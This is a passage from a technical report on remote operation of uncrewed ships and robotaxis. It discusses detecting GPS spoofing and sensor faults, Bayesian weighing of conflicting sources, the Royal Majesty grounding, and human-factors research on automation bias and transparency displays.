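| Wrong compass heading | Land rotated, so distant echoes are further out of place | Shows the same true position | Have no trouble |
| Old or inaccurate chart | Some features out of place, others correct | Shows the same true position | Have no trouble |

Radar can show that a position is false, but not whether the cause is an antenna fault or spoofing. Checking a second receiver can often distinguish the two, although receivers that agree may both be wrong. Reports from other ships also help. The ATSB noted that no other vessel in the area reported an error, which counts against spoofing. The distinction matters because switching to another receiver fixes an antenna fault but usually does not help against spoofing.

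In the Rosco Poplar incident, an operator ashore also chose a poor check. At 3.13 am the traffic centre's software raised a grounding alert and drew several estimated positions for the ship. The operator assumed a software error, saw that the ship was now moving away from the reef, and spent the next minutes investigating the software and calling colleagues, who could not see the ship either. The operator started calling the ship at 3.30 and reached it at 3.36. A radio call would have immediately established whether the alert was a software error or the ship was beside a reef. It would not have changed the outcome, because the ship had already turned, but the operator did not know that for certain. The centre had no radar covering the area, so the people on board were its best independent source. With an uncrewed ship, the operator would have needed a live camera or the ship's own radar.

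Comparing a ship's satellite position with dead reckoning is a weaker check than operators may suppose, because slow spoofing can look like the effect of a current. The absence of an alarm is therefore little reassurance that the position is right. Bhatti and Humphreys steered a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean off course with false GPS signals, and calculated how well this comparison could detect such an attack. They set their detector to give one false alarm a month on average and used the best interval between comparisons, about 100 minutes. The worst attack they considered still had a 67% chance of taking the ship three kilometres off track undetected. For a limit of 400 metres or less, the chance of exceeding it undetected was above 90%.

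The vehicle also travels further during each check, and an operator can become absorbed in finding the cause. A time limit helps. If the check has not given an answer by then, the operator treats the position as false.

### Recording

An operator steering a ship away from a reef has no time to write notes, so software should save the readings from all sources automatically and let the operator mark the moment with one key. The log must include which sensor was in use. On Rosco Poplar, investigators could not tell from the recordings which of the three GPS units the crew had selected.

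Recording also protects the next operator. The Nautical Institute's *One grounding not enough to warrant attention* describes a 2 am change of watch on a crewed ship while alarms were sounding for a lost GPS signal. The officer going off duty had seen the problem before and assumed, without checking, that the relieving officer knew its cause and remedy. Arora encourages masters to report interference to bodies such as the US Coast Guard's Navigation Center. These reports let other ships prepare.

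### Bayes' rule and a doubtful position

The decision in step four needs a probability, and Bayes' rule shows how evidence should change one. It is simplest with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the position is false, divided by the probability of seeing it if the position is true. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The further the ratio is from 1 in either direction, the more the evidence changes the odds.

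In this example, which uses illustrative numbers, an uncrewed ship is in waters where other ships have reported interference. Before checking anything, the operator puts the chance that the satellite position is false at 2%. The radar then shows a headland half a mile from its charted location. Such a mismatch appears in 95% of cases where the satellite position is false and in 3% of cases where it is true.

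- Old odds: 0.02 ÷ 0.98 = 0.0204, or about 1 to 49
- Likelihood ratio: 0.95 ÷ 0.03 = 31.7
- New odds: 0.0204 × 31.7 = 0.646
- Probability: 0.646 ÷ 1.646 = 39%

After a mismatch this strong, the probability that the position is false is 39%, which is lower than many people expect. In 10,000 passages like this one, the position is false in 200, and 190 of those produce a mismatch. The position is true in the other 9,800, and 3% of those, or 294, also produce a mismatch. A false position therefore accounts for 190 of the 484 mismatches, or 39%.

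The operator now looks at the echo sounder, and the depth does not fit the chart either. That happens in 70% of cases where the position is false and 5% of cases where it is true, a ratio of 14. The odds that the position is false rise to 0.646 × 14 = 9.05, and the probability to about 90%.

### Counting one receiver twice

The ship's AIS and chart display take their position from the same receiver, so they agree whether that position is right or wrong. Their agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not change the probability that the position is right.

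Suppose that, after seeing the radar mismatch, the operator treats AIS as an independent source that would agree with a true position 95% of the time and with a false one only 5% of the time. The assumed ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 1 to 19. It cuts the probability that the position is false from 39% to 3%, which makes a serious warning look like a minor anomaly.

The same mistake can also make a fault seem more likely than it is. The headland's echo matches neither the chart display nor the position broadcast by AIS. An operator who counts these as two mismatches multiplies by 31.7 twice and arrives at 95%, although the radar has provided only one piece of evidence.

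Two checks are often partly dependent. Radar and the echo sounder measure different things, but the operator compares both with the same chart. If the chart is old, the coastline and the depths may both be wrong. Suppose that when the position is correct but the radar already fails to match, the depth also fails to match in 30% of cases instead of 5%. The depth reading's ratio then falls from 14 to 2.3, and the final probability that the position is wrong falls from 90% to 60%. Designers should therefore estimate how often the second check gives a false mismatch when the first already has.

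### When to act

Let *p* be the probability that the position is false. If the operator slows the ship and the position turns out to be true, the cost is *A*, mostly lost time. If the operator carries on and the position is false, the cost is *M*, the harm that slowing down would have prevented. The expected cost of slowing is (1 − *p*) × *A*, and the expected cost of carrying on is *p* × *M*. Slowing is the better choice when

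*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *A*, which means *p* > *A* ÷ (*A* + *M*)

With costs of 1 and 20, the threshold is 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%. The original 2% was below it, but the 39% after the radar mismatch is far above it, so the ship should slow down even though its reported position is still more likely to be right than wrong. Any evidence with a ratio above about 2.5 would have been enough to justify slowing down.

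The depth reading cannot change that decision. If the depth had matched the chart, the probability would have dropped to 17%, still well over 5%. An operator who waits for the echo sounder before slowing down only loses time.

The depth reading can matter when acting needlessly would cause a larger loss. Suppose stopping the ship and calling a tug needlessly causes a loss of 10, and failing to do so when the position is false causes a loss of 20. The threshold for acting is then 10 ÷ 30, or 33%. After the radar mismatch, the probability that the position is false is just above this threshold. A matching depth would bring it well below the threshold and a mismatch would raise it to 90%, so the extra check is worth making if time allows.

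*M* is easy to overstate because it includes only the harm that the action prevents. If slowing down would prevent just half of the expected damage, *M* falls from 20 to 10 and the threshold rises to 9%.

### The same calculation on a road

A robotaxi has stopped because its lidar shows something solid in the lane, while its camera shows what looks like steam from a manhole. The remote operator must decide whether to advise the car to continue. Based on similar cases, the operator estimates a 20% chance that something solid is there.

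If hitting an object is 200 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should wait until the chance of an object falls below 1 in 201, or about 0.5%. Radar detects nothing in the steam. It would miss a solid object 10% of the time and detects nothing 98% of the time when there is only steam, so the probability of an object drops from 20% to 2.5%, which is still too high. A second camera then shows the road surface through the cloud, which would happen 5% of the time with an object there and 80% of the time without one. The probability falls to about 0.2%, and the operator can advise the car to proceed slowly.

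The answer depends on where the car is standing. On a quiet street, waiting does little harm. If the car is blocking a fire engine, the harm from waiting might be 20, which raises the threshold to 20 ÷ 220, or 9%. The radar result alone would then justify moving. Stopping is a good first action only where a stationary vehicle is safe, and the operator may do better to send the car round the object or back the way it came. These numbers are also illustrative.

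### Voting, fusion and fault isolation in software

Software settles most source disagreements before an operator sees them. The method determines which ones it settles wrongly.

**Majority voting** takes the reading that most sources agree on. If three independent sources are each wrong 5% of the time, at least two are wrong at once only 0.7% of the time. If two of the three share a receiver, that pair always wins the vote and the error rate goes back to 5%. On Rosco Poplar, a vote among displays would have favored the false position seven to two, with only the radar echo and the navigation light against it. Voting suits sensors of the same type that have separate power, wiring and antennas. A display that reports "two to one" should also name the outvoted source.

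Voting also fails when sensors measure different things. For example, lidar cannot check a camera's reading of a traffic light because it does not detect colour. Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short* quotes Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov as saying that cameras, lidar and radar are "not backups to each other".

**Reliability-weighted fusion** averages the readings and gives more weight to the more accurate ones. In the usual version, each weight is 1 divided by the square of the sensor's typical error. Suppose the satellite receiver reports an error of 10 metres, a radar fix has an error of 100 metres, and the two positions are 900 metres apart. The radar gets about 1% of the weight, so the fused position is only 9 metres from the satellite position, with a stated error of just under 10 metres. The operator sees a single, seemingly precise position, although the two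 sources are about nine times farther apart than their errors would normally make them.

Fusion works well for small random errors, which the operator has no reason to see. It fails when a sensor is badly wrong but still reports high accuracy, as Rosco Poplar's GPS unit did. At about the time the unit failed, its accuracy indicator, on which lower numbers are better, went from 5 to 1 and stayed there. Fusion software that relied on the indicator would have given the unit more weight after the fault than before it. Designers can prevent this by measuring the gap between sources before averaging them and alerting the operator when the gap is too large for normal error to explain.

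**Fault isolation** uses such gaps to find the faulty source. The software predicts what each sensor should show from the others and matches the pattern of differences to known faults, as in the table of explanations for a radar mismatch. Two independent sources can reveal a fault, but a third is needed to identify which of them has it. *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation* (2026) proposes separating communication faults and single-ship sensor faults before looking for interference across several ships. Winkel, Willems and colleagues (2026), in *SeaSpoofFinder*, also require several ships to show consistent false positions. Their method still fails to filter out some artefacts in busy waters, such as data gaps, and they conclude that AIS alone cannot establish the cause.

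Comparing sources to isolate a faulty one can miss the fault when the sources share a cause of error. In June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket with 1,509 people on board. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1995), a letter from the American accident investigation board, explains that the autopilot compared the GPS position with its own dead reckoning and would sound an alarm if they differed by more than 200 metres. A GPS antenna cable had come loose, and the GPS unit had switched to dead reckoning using the same compass and speed log as the autopilot. The two positions therefore agreed while the ship drifted more than 17 miles from its displayed position.

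The GPS unit marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot software did not read the mark. After the accident, officers found that a separate radio-navigation receiver showed the correct position. The autopilot could use only one of the two receivers at a time, so it never compared them. The NTSB concluded that comparing independent receivers and sounding an alarm when they disagreed might have prevented the grounding.

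Some engineers instead prefer fewer types of sensor. Electrek (2025) quotes Tesla's Elon Musk as asking, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" He argues that this ambiguity increases risk and gave it as the reason Waymo's cars could not drive on motorways. Waymo opened motorway rides to some passengers a few months later. It has since suspended them, but the published reasons concern closed lanes, not disagreement between sensors. Musk has a point about poorly designed software, which can brake for every false radar echo. But removing the radar leaves both the software and the operator with nothing to check the camera against when it is wrong.

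Operators do not need to see every disagreement. One that lasts for a fraction of a second, or that leads to the same action whichever source is right, only adds to their load. At a false-mismatch rate of 3%, software that compared radar and chart once a minute on six ships would produce about 11 false notices an hour. Hiding too much is also harmful. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) cites evidence that stress increases and decisions get worse when the operator and the system understand a situation differently. A sensible rule is to show operators a disagreement when the right action depends on which source is correct and the software cannot isolate the fault. The notice should identify which sources conflict, which share a cause and which check to make next.

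### Where the probabilities come from

The 2% starting figure is the hardest to defend. The best public data come from *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026), which covers the AIS tracks of about 379,000 vessels from late November 2024 to early February 2025. The study's software flagged a vessel when at least 70% of its reports over half an hour were physically implausible, for example because they showed it on land, moving faster than 60 knots or more than five kilometres from its predicted position. It flagged 2,663 vessels, or 0.7%, for a total of 31,328 hours. Grouping ships that showed trouble together gave 31 hotspots, and at least 22 of these had strong evidence of spoofing. In 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, the median share of flagged vessels was below 0.1%.

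The flagged time averages about five minutes per vessel in more than two months. A starting figure of 2% at any given moment is therefore far too high for an average ship on an average day and plausible only where interference is common or recent. Raymaker and colleagues also found wide uncertainty within single hotspots. Near the Canary Islands, the peak monthly count was seven vessels under strict criteria and 403 under loose ones.

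These data also leave out some of the most dangerous cases. A half-mile error in a satellite position is well below the five-kilometre limit. Rosco Poplar's fault would have been excluded for that reason, and also because it affected only one ship. Raymaker and colleagues therefore describe their figures as a lower bound on spoofing. No comparable count exists for small, slow errors, so a centre has to estimate how often they occur from its own fleet's records.

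Local information should change the starting figure considerably. The study found spoofing in January 2025 at the place where MSC Antonia went aground that May, so a centre with a map of past interference could have treated the area as suspect months earlier. Notices of planned tests help too. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes an hour on the night of 29 January 2026 when seven ships approaching Long Beach reported GPS outages. The likely cause was a military-range test on a schedule that the Coast Guard publishes monthly, but many mariners may not have known about it. A centre can load such schedules into its software and automatically raise the starting figure for the affected hours and area.

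The following results use the same radar and depth example with different inputs. The depth figures stay at 70% and 5%.

| Starting probability | Radar mismatch when the position is true | After radar mismatch | After radar and depth mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 3% | 31% |
| 2% | 3% | 39% | 90% |
| 10% | 3% | 78% | 98% |
| 2% | 20% | 9% | 58% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 0.5% | 6% |

The probabilities vary widely, but the decision varies less. With a 5% threshold, a radar mismatch alone justifies slowing down in three of the five rows, and both mismatches together justify it in all five. A centre that knows its starting figure only to within a factor of ten can run the calculation at both ends of the range, and if the action is the same at both, it doesn't need a better estimate.

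The radar's false-mismatch rate deserves more effort than its detection rate. Lowering the detection rate from 95% to 80% reduces the 39% probability only to 35%, while raising the false-mismatch rate from 3% to 20% reduces it to 9%. The 3% figure may well be too low. Bhatti and Humphreys say that radar and charts often align poorly even in normal conditions, because of tides, coarse charts and measurement errors, and that many crews do not attempt the comparison or would not trust it.

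A centre can measure the rate of false mismatches by running the comparison on ordinary voyages where it has confirmed the position by other means. It can measure how often the comparison detects false positions by adding false offsets to recorded voyages and replaying them. Even if 100 independent checks on true positions produce no mismatches, the real rate of false mismatches could be as high as 3%. An operator who assumed it was zero would treat the first mismatch as proof that the position was false.

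## How operators misjudge sources, and what reliability displays change

Operators' trust in a source depends on its reliability, but also on whether it is a person or a machine, how busy they are and how well other sources have performed. The calculations for weighing sources leave out these other influences and assume that operators trust each source as much as its reliability warrants. Researchers call accepting wrong advice misuse and rejecting correct advice disuse. A display can reduce one of these errors without changing the other, so designers need to know which they are trying to prevent.

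Most of the evidence comes from students doing laboratory tasks and from accidents with crews on board. It is better at showing how people misjudge sources than at predicting how often remote operators will do so.

### How the Royal Majesty's officers explained away the evidence

By the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty had been following a false GPS position for more than a day. NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) describes the contrary evidence that reached the bridge before the ship ran aground near Nantucket:

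- At about 6.45 pm the chief officer saw a radar echo where the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes should have been. Glare hid the object itself, and the officer assumed it was that buoy. It was probably a different one, marking a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes.
- At about 8.30 pm a lookout reported a yellow light. Both lookouts then reported high red lights, which were on Nantucket and not normally visible from the lanes. The second officer, who had taken over the watch, acknowledged the reports and took no action.
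- The next buoy in the lanes never appeared. The second officer told the master that it had, and later explained that the GPS showed the ship on track and that "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy".
- Shortly after 10.10 pm a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer again took no action, and the ship ran aground at 10.25.

The officers showed automation bias, the tendency to let an automated system's output replace one's own search for evidence. They interpreted each cue to fit the map display, taking a radar echo in roughly the right place as confirmation of the map and attributing a missing buoy to a radar failure. The NTSB concluded that they were in effect "sailing the map display".

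The master repeatedly visited or telephoned the bridge and seemed to have plenty of reassurance. The positions plotted on the chart were on track, the map on the radar screen matched them, and both officers reported passing their buoys. But the plotted positions and the map both came from GPS, and the second officer had reported a buoy because of what the GPS showed. A person's report can therefore be wrong for the same reason as an instrument's reading. A supervisor in an operations centre can make the same mistake by asking an operator to confirm a position, if the operator just reads it from the same screen. It is better to ask what the operator saw, and on which sensor, than to ask whether the vehicle or ship is on track.

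The GPS unit had given an easily missed warning when it switched to dead reckoning. It chirped like a wristwatch for one second in total, then showed the letters SOL and DR on a screen about three inches high. The watch officers knew what the letters meant, but all testified they had not seen them. The unit could also have triggered an external alarm, but nobody had connected one. The officers relied instead on the autopilot's position alarm, which had sounded during earlier GPS failures. The researchers Wiener and Curry call this a primary/backup inversion, in which people come to depend on a backup alarm and stop looking at the main indicator. The NTSB thought three and a half years of reliable GPS might also have convinced the officers that they did not need a second source.

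The chief officer testified to comparing the GPS with a separate radio-navigation receiver at 5 pm and 6 pm and finding them about a mile apart. That is hard to reconcile with an error that had been growing for more than a day, and the investigators concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two. The second officer had also cut the radar's range from twelve miles to six, and Nantucket would have been visible at the twelve-mile setting.

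The investigators assembled these cues afterwards, knowing what they meant. The cues reached the bridge over nearly four hours and two watches, and the chief officer did not mention at the handover how uncertain the first buoy's identification had been. An operations centre could keep a running list of unexplained observations for each ship and pass it on at every change of watch. A missing buoy is much harder to dismiss when it is listed beneath an unconfirmed buoy and two sets of unexpected lights.

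### When a person and a machine give different advice

The Royal Majesty's officers trusted a machine too much, but people can also trust one too little. In 2002 a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were on course to collide. The cargo crew received automated instructions to descend, and the Russian crew received automated instructions to climb. The cargo crew obeyed, but the Russian crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, and the planes collided.

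Pearson, Welk and colleagues, in *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids*, cite this accident as the reason for their experiment. They asked 126 students to choose the safest of three routes for a military convoy through a hostile city. One route looked safest on a map of past bomb sites and enemy territory. An intelligence officer recommended another in a 30-second video, and neither source supported the third. Some students saw the map first, some the video first, and others both together.

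The students did not follow one source significantly more often than the other, but their trust ratings varied with the risk and workload they perceived. Those who perceived more risk trusted the officer more, with a standardised coefficient of 0.20. A student one standard deviation above average in perceived risk would typically rate their trust in the officer a fifth of a standard deviation higher. Those who reported a higher workload trusted the map less, with a coefficient of −0.23. Students who were more trusting in general also trusted both sources more, and this association was stronger, with coefficients of 0.50 for the officer and 0.34 for the map.

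These effects are small, and their causes are uncertain. The students rated risk, workload and trust after choosing a route, so distrust of the map might have made the task feel harder. The workload questionnaire was also inconsistent, with a reliability score of 0.49, below the 0.7 that researchers usually want. Pearson and colleagues acknowledge that the map was not true automation, since it did not take over any work.

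In an earlier version of the task, Lyons and Stokes (2012) varied the risk directly and found that their 40 participants relied more on the automated tool when the risk was higher. Pearson and colleagues question whether the human adviser in that study was equally consistent in every trial, which could have affected the result. A centre therefore cannot reliably predict from these two experiments whether danger will make operators favour people or machines.

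Experience may make operators more likely to reject the advice of both sources. *Leading the Convoy* compared 126 students with 29 members of US special operations forces on the same task. A significantly higher proportion of the military group chose the route that neither adviser had recommended. The military group also perceived less risk (3.1 against 4.5) and less workload (32 against 46). The groups differed in age as well as training, with the military group averaging 38 years old and the students 19. Choosing against both advisers may reflect expertise or overconfidence. A centre that recruits ships' captains or experienced lorry drivers should expect some of both, and should ask operators who reject all the advice what evidence they are using instead.

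In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave participants in an X-ray screening task simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Participants often disregarded good advice from either source. Among those who used advice, people who liked the automation more than the human increasingly relied on it during the first half of the task. In the second half, neither relative liking nor relative trust predicted whose advice they followed. First impressions may therefore affect reliance early on, which is a reason to let new operators see each source fail during training.

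### Workload changes trust and behaviour differently

Research on workload appears contradictory. Pearson and colleagues found that people who felt busier trusted automation less, but they cite work by Biros and colleagues in which people relied on it more when their workload was higher. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* cites evidence that trust in automation rises as a task gets harder.

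Part of the explanation may be that trust is an attitude and reliance is an action. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports only a weak correlation between trust in an automated aid and compliance with its advice, and cites a meta-analysis with an even weaker average correlation. A high workload may increase compliance without increasing trust. An operator with three vehicles in difficulty might doubt the software but accept its answer anyway because checking would take too long.

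A centre therefore cannot rely on questionnaires to find out whether its operators are well calibrated. It should record how often they accept right and wrong advice, separately for busy and quiet periods.

### One bad source can affect trust in another

Operators usually have several sources at once, some more reliable than others. Keller and Rice distinguish component-specific trust, in which people judge each aid separately, from system-wide trust, in which they judge all the aids as a whole. The difference matters when an operator has just noticed a lidar error and must decide whether to trust the radar.

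Ross (2008), in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, studied how people judge two sources at once, using a simulated search of an office building by uncrewed ground vehicles. Participants worked with two teammates, which they believed to be two people, two similar robots or two different robots. They adjusted their trust to each teammate's actual reliability, as component-specific trust would predict. But when one teammate was less reliable, its performance also biased how reliable the other seemed and how much participants relied on it. The size and direction of this bias depended on the type of teammate, so an unreliable source does not always lower trust in a reliable one.

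Displays can make it easier to judge sources separately. A robotaxi alert that reads "front camera dirty, radar and lidar normal" limits the operator's doubt to one sensor, whereas "perception degraded" casts doubt on everything the vehicle detects. But when several readings depend on the same faulty sensor, the operator should doubt them all. If a ship's satellite receiver gives the wrong position, the operator should also doubt the AIS position, which comes from that receiver, but not the radar's measurement of distance to a headland. A useful display would mark every reading that depends on the faulty sensor and no others.

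Ross also found that after an obvious error, participants were less likely to agree with a human teammate than with a robot that had made the same error. This could be a problem for operators who depend on people at the scene. A police control room that gave a wrong answer an hour ago may still be the only source that can confirm whether the person directing traffic is an officer.

### What explanations of advice change

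In this research, transparency means showing operators how software produced its advice and the predicted result of following it. Researchers at the University of Western Australia have repeatedly tested transparency with one laboratory task, in which participants choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for a mission. They consider travel time, fuel use, how easily others could spot the vehicle, and hazards such as rain along each route. Software called the Recommender suggests one of the two.

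At low transparency, the display shows the weight the software gives each factor. At high transparency, bar charts also show the score it calculated for each vehicle and the hazards it included. Participants can then catch an error by noticing that a hazard on the map is missing from the chart.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested 131 students on 200 missions each, with advice from software that was right 75% of the time. About half of the students also saw a label describing the software as "somewhat" or "highly" confident in its advice.

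| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Low transparency, no confidence label | 85% | 72% |
| High transparency, no confidence label | 91% | 73% |
| "Somewhat confident" label | 87% | 74% |
| "Highly confident" label | 91% | 64% |

The last two rows combine both levels of transparency. For students without confidence labels, high transparency reduced the average time for a correct decision from 11.9 to 10.7 seconds and perceived workload from 4.6 to 4.3 on a ten-point scale, so extra information does not necessarily slow people down. The charts may have saved students some arithmetic.

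High transparency greatly reduced disuse but barely affected misuse. The researchers explain this with two measures, sensitivity (how well people tell right advice from wrong) and response bias (how inclined they are to agree in general). High transparency raised students' sensitivity from 1.79 to 2.18, where zero would be guessing, but it also made them more inclined to agree. Both changes helped students accept right advice, but their effects on rejecting wrong advice roughly cancelled out.

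The software may have helped only a little. On practice missions without it, students chose correctly about 83% of the time. The table's figures work out to about 82% correct in the first row and 86.5% in the second. Practice was short and came first, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that unexplained advice may add little when people can already do the task well.

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 participants used a Recommender that was either 65% or 90% reliable and had to judge whether its information was accurate. With lower transparency, participants handled correct advice worse when the Recommender was less reliable, but this difference disappeared with high transparency. High transparency also reduced the average time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds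 and workload from 57.6 to 53.0 out of 100.

More transparency did not protect participants from the reliable software's rare mistakes. Those with high transparency rejected 76% of the unreliable version's wrong advice but only 65% of the reliable version's, possibly because they checked the reliable version less closely. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak, because the reliable version gave each person at most 12 wrong recommendations and the wider statistical test found no significant interaction. But the pattern resembles the Royal Majesty case, in which officers stopped checking a GPS unit that had worked well for years.

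### A worked example with robotaxis

Suppose that software at a robotaxi centre responds to 1,000 requests with one proposal each, such as "pass the stopped lorry on the left", and that 95% of the proposals are right. Suppose also that the operators accept or reject them at the same rates as the students who saw no confidence labels.

- With low transparency, operators reject 142 of the 950 right answers and accept 14 of the 50 wrong ones.
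- With high transparency, they reject 86 right answers and still accept about 14 wrong ones.

The more transparent display prevents more than 50 needless delays but almost no dangerous manoeuvres. Preventing the delays may well make it worthwhile. If operators also checked less because the software was usually right, and rejected only 65% of its mistakes, they would accept 17 or 18 wrong answers.

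These rates come from students and a different task, so a centre has to measure its own rates. But the example shows why approval by an operator who has read an explanation is a weak safeguard. For manoeuvres that could seriously hurt someone, the centre also needs a check that does not depend on the software's reasoning, such as unlabelled video from another angle.

### Confidence labels and other disappointing results

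The confidence labels in the 2024 experiment reflected the advice's accuracy. "Highly confident" advice was right in 45 of 50 cases, and "somewhat confident" advice in 30 of 50. Students used the labels, but Tatasciore and colleagues found no overall benefit. The "somewhat confident" label made students reject more of both the wrong and the right advice, while the "highly confident" label made them accept more of both.

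One reason may be that the labels did not change the best response. Even "somewhat confident" advice was right more often than wrong, so a student who could not check it should still have accepted it. The label could help only if it led students to check more closely, and they were no better at telling right advice from wrong when the software was less confident. Confidence information should be more useful when it would change the best response, for example when a possible object in the road makes it worth waiting.

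Tatasciore and colleagues also describe earlier experiments with mixed results. McGuirl and Sarter showed pilots an aid's current confidence in its advice about ice on the aircraft. These pilots showed less automation bias than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability, but many rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right. Bartlett and McCarley asked people to judge whether an image contained more blue or orange dots, and showed them an aid's certainty as a rating, an odds ratio or a percentage. None of these formats improved their use of the aid.

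Another option is to let operators request explanations only when they want them. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested this in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), which reports two experiments with 73 and 88 participants and software that was 80% reliable. Participants requested high transparency on about 41% of missions, more often when a mission seemed difficult. In the second experiment, 21 participants never requested it and 12 always did. A larger penalty for mistakes did not change how often participants asked. Having the option did not make participants more accurate than a fixed display did.

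High transparency did not significantly improve overall accuracy in either experiment, even when it was always on, although in the second it increased acceptance of right advice. The researchers therefore combined six of their group's experiments. Transparency improved acceptance of right advice and overall sensitivity, but not rejection of wrong advice, and it made people more inclined to agree. In the comparisons with data on time and workload, people decided faster and perceived less workload. The combined result is more trustworthy than any single experiment, but one group ran all six, using much the same task with novices. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite a study by Bhaskara and colleagues in which more transparency made people worse at telling right advice from wrong.

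Lehman (2019), in *The Effects of Automation Transparency and Reliability on Task Shedding*, found that explanations in a military surveillance task changed neither people's trust in the automation nor how often they handed work to it. People trusted the automation more when it was more reliable, but they did not hand over more work to it, even when keeping the work made them run out of time. Lehman suggests that the main task left participants too busy to use the explanations. This is a concern for operations centres, where operators are most likely to need an explanation when they have the least time to read it.

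### Transparency in ship collision avoidance

The ship research used experienced navigators, which makes it more relevant to operations centres than the student experiments. *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, reports a 2024 experiment in which 34 navigators were asked to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The designs came from observations and interviews with 11 navigators and workshops with five. Van de Merwe (2023) divides what such a system can show into the objects it has detected, the risks it has identified, the action it plans and how it is carrying out that action.

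Van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload. It describes transparency as an important condition for safe supervision. Its review of 17 earlier articles found that transparency had a promising effect on performance, without adding mental workload, when people supervised a system or responded to its proposals.

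These results support showing navigators more of the system's reasoning, but understanding a planned turn is only part of judging whether it is safe. If the software has missed a fishing boat, it can clearly explain a turn that would hit the boat, and the operator can discover the omission only by comparing the explanation with the radar or video. The student experiments suggest that people often do not make that comparison well enough, even when the data they need are on the screen.

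Mariners share this concern. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) surveyed professional seafarers and nautical students between December 2025 and April 2026. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it, and about half of those were captains or officers of the watch. Respondents viewed images of one straightforward encounter and one in dense traffic, first without advice and then with the output of a simulated AI assistant.

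Respondents generally disagreed that the assistant was deceptive or unreliable, but were neutral about positive statements of trust. Their trust did not differ significantly between the two encounters, or by age or sea experience. Most said the assistant had not changed what they intended to do. This is weak evidence that they judged independently, because their own answers mostly matched the expected ones and the assistant was always right. The survey therefore did not test how they would respond to wrong advice.

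Their written comments are more useful to designers. Respondents worried about faulty sensors, GPS spoofing and jamming, extra alarms, and distraction on the bridge. Some feared that junior officers would stop learning to judge traffic for themselves, and one wrote that the officer of the watch "would stop thinking by himself". Others thought that an assistant could save time or give young officers confidence. Either benefit could also encourage overreliance, since an officer who feels more confident may check less.

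### Choosing what to display

Designers can describe a source's reliability in several ways, and each answers a different question for the operator.

| Display | Road example | Ship example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability percentage | "Object labels 95% reliable" | "Position 98% reliable" | An average hides today's fog or jamming |
| Sensor health | "Front camera dirty" | "No satellite position for 28 hours" | A healthy sensor can receive false signals |
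| Data behind a judgement | Unlabelled video beside the labelled view | Radar echoes laid over the chart | Takes time and skill to interpret |
| Reasons for a proposed action | "Moving left because cones close the right lane" | "Turning right to give way to the ferry" | Can make wrong advice more persuasive |
| Disagreement flag | "Lidar shows an object; radar does not" | "Radar and GNSS positions differ by half a mile" | Misses faults that the sources share |

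A reliability percentage is the easiest reliability display to add and probably the least useful on its own. It shows how often a source has been correct in the past, but operators need to know whether the source is correct at the moment. If designers use a percentage, they should calculate it for the current conditions, such as fog at night, and show how many cases it is based on.

Displays should show sensor health prominently and explain the consequences of a fault. The Royal Majesty's GPS unit displayed its status, but the map continued to show a precise position. Over the voyage, the error grew by an average of about half a mile an hour. If the map had shown a circle of possible positions widening at that rate, its radius would have been about 15 miles by the time the chief officer saw the first buoy, and the officer could not have identified the buoy from its position alone. Designers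 would have to estimate the rate in advance from likely currents and winds, but even a circle based on a rough estimate would have been better than a single point.

Operators need the underlying data to find what the software has missed. The data should come from the sensor as directly as possible, since a chart of the software's calculations may repeat its errors. In the student experiments, participants could find mistakes because the original hazards remained visible on the map. Plain video lets a robotaxi operator check the software in the same way.

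Operators accept good advice more quickly when the display gives reasons for the recommended action. To limit automation bias, the display can state both what the software checked and what it did not. For example, "Lane clear on lidar; no camera view behind the lorry" shows the operator what to investigate, which an operator who sees only "lane clear" could easily miss. This wording is a reasonable inference from the experiments, but none of the uncrewed-vehicle studies tested it.

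Those studies did not test disagreement flags either. The case for them rests largely on accidents such as the Royal Majesty's grounding. As with other alerts, the rate of false flags will affect whether operators keep responding to them.

### Showing uncertainty or resolving it

Designers disagree about how much of this information an operator should see. Those who favour showing uncertainty argue that operators cannot adjust their trust to changing conditions if the display always looks equally certain. Operators may also have information the software lacks, such as that a lorry has just blocked the view of a police officer. And they often remain responsible for the result, which is hard to justify if they could not see that the evidence was weak.

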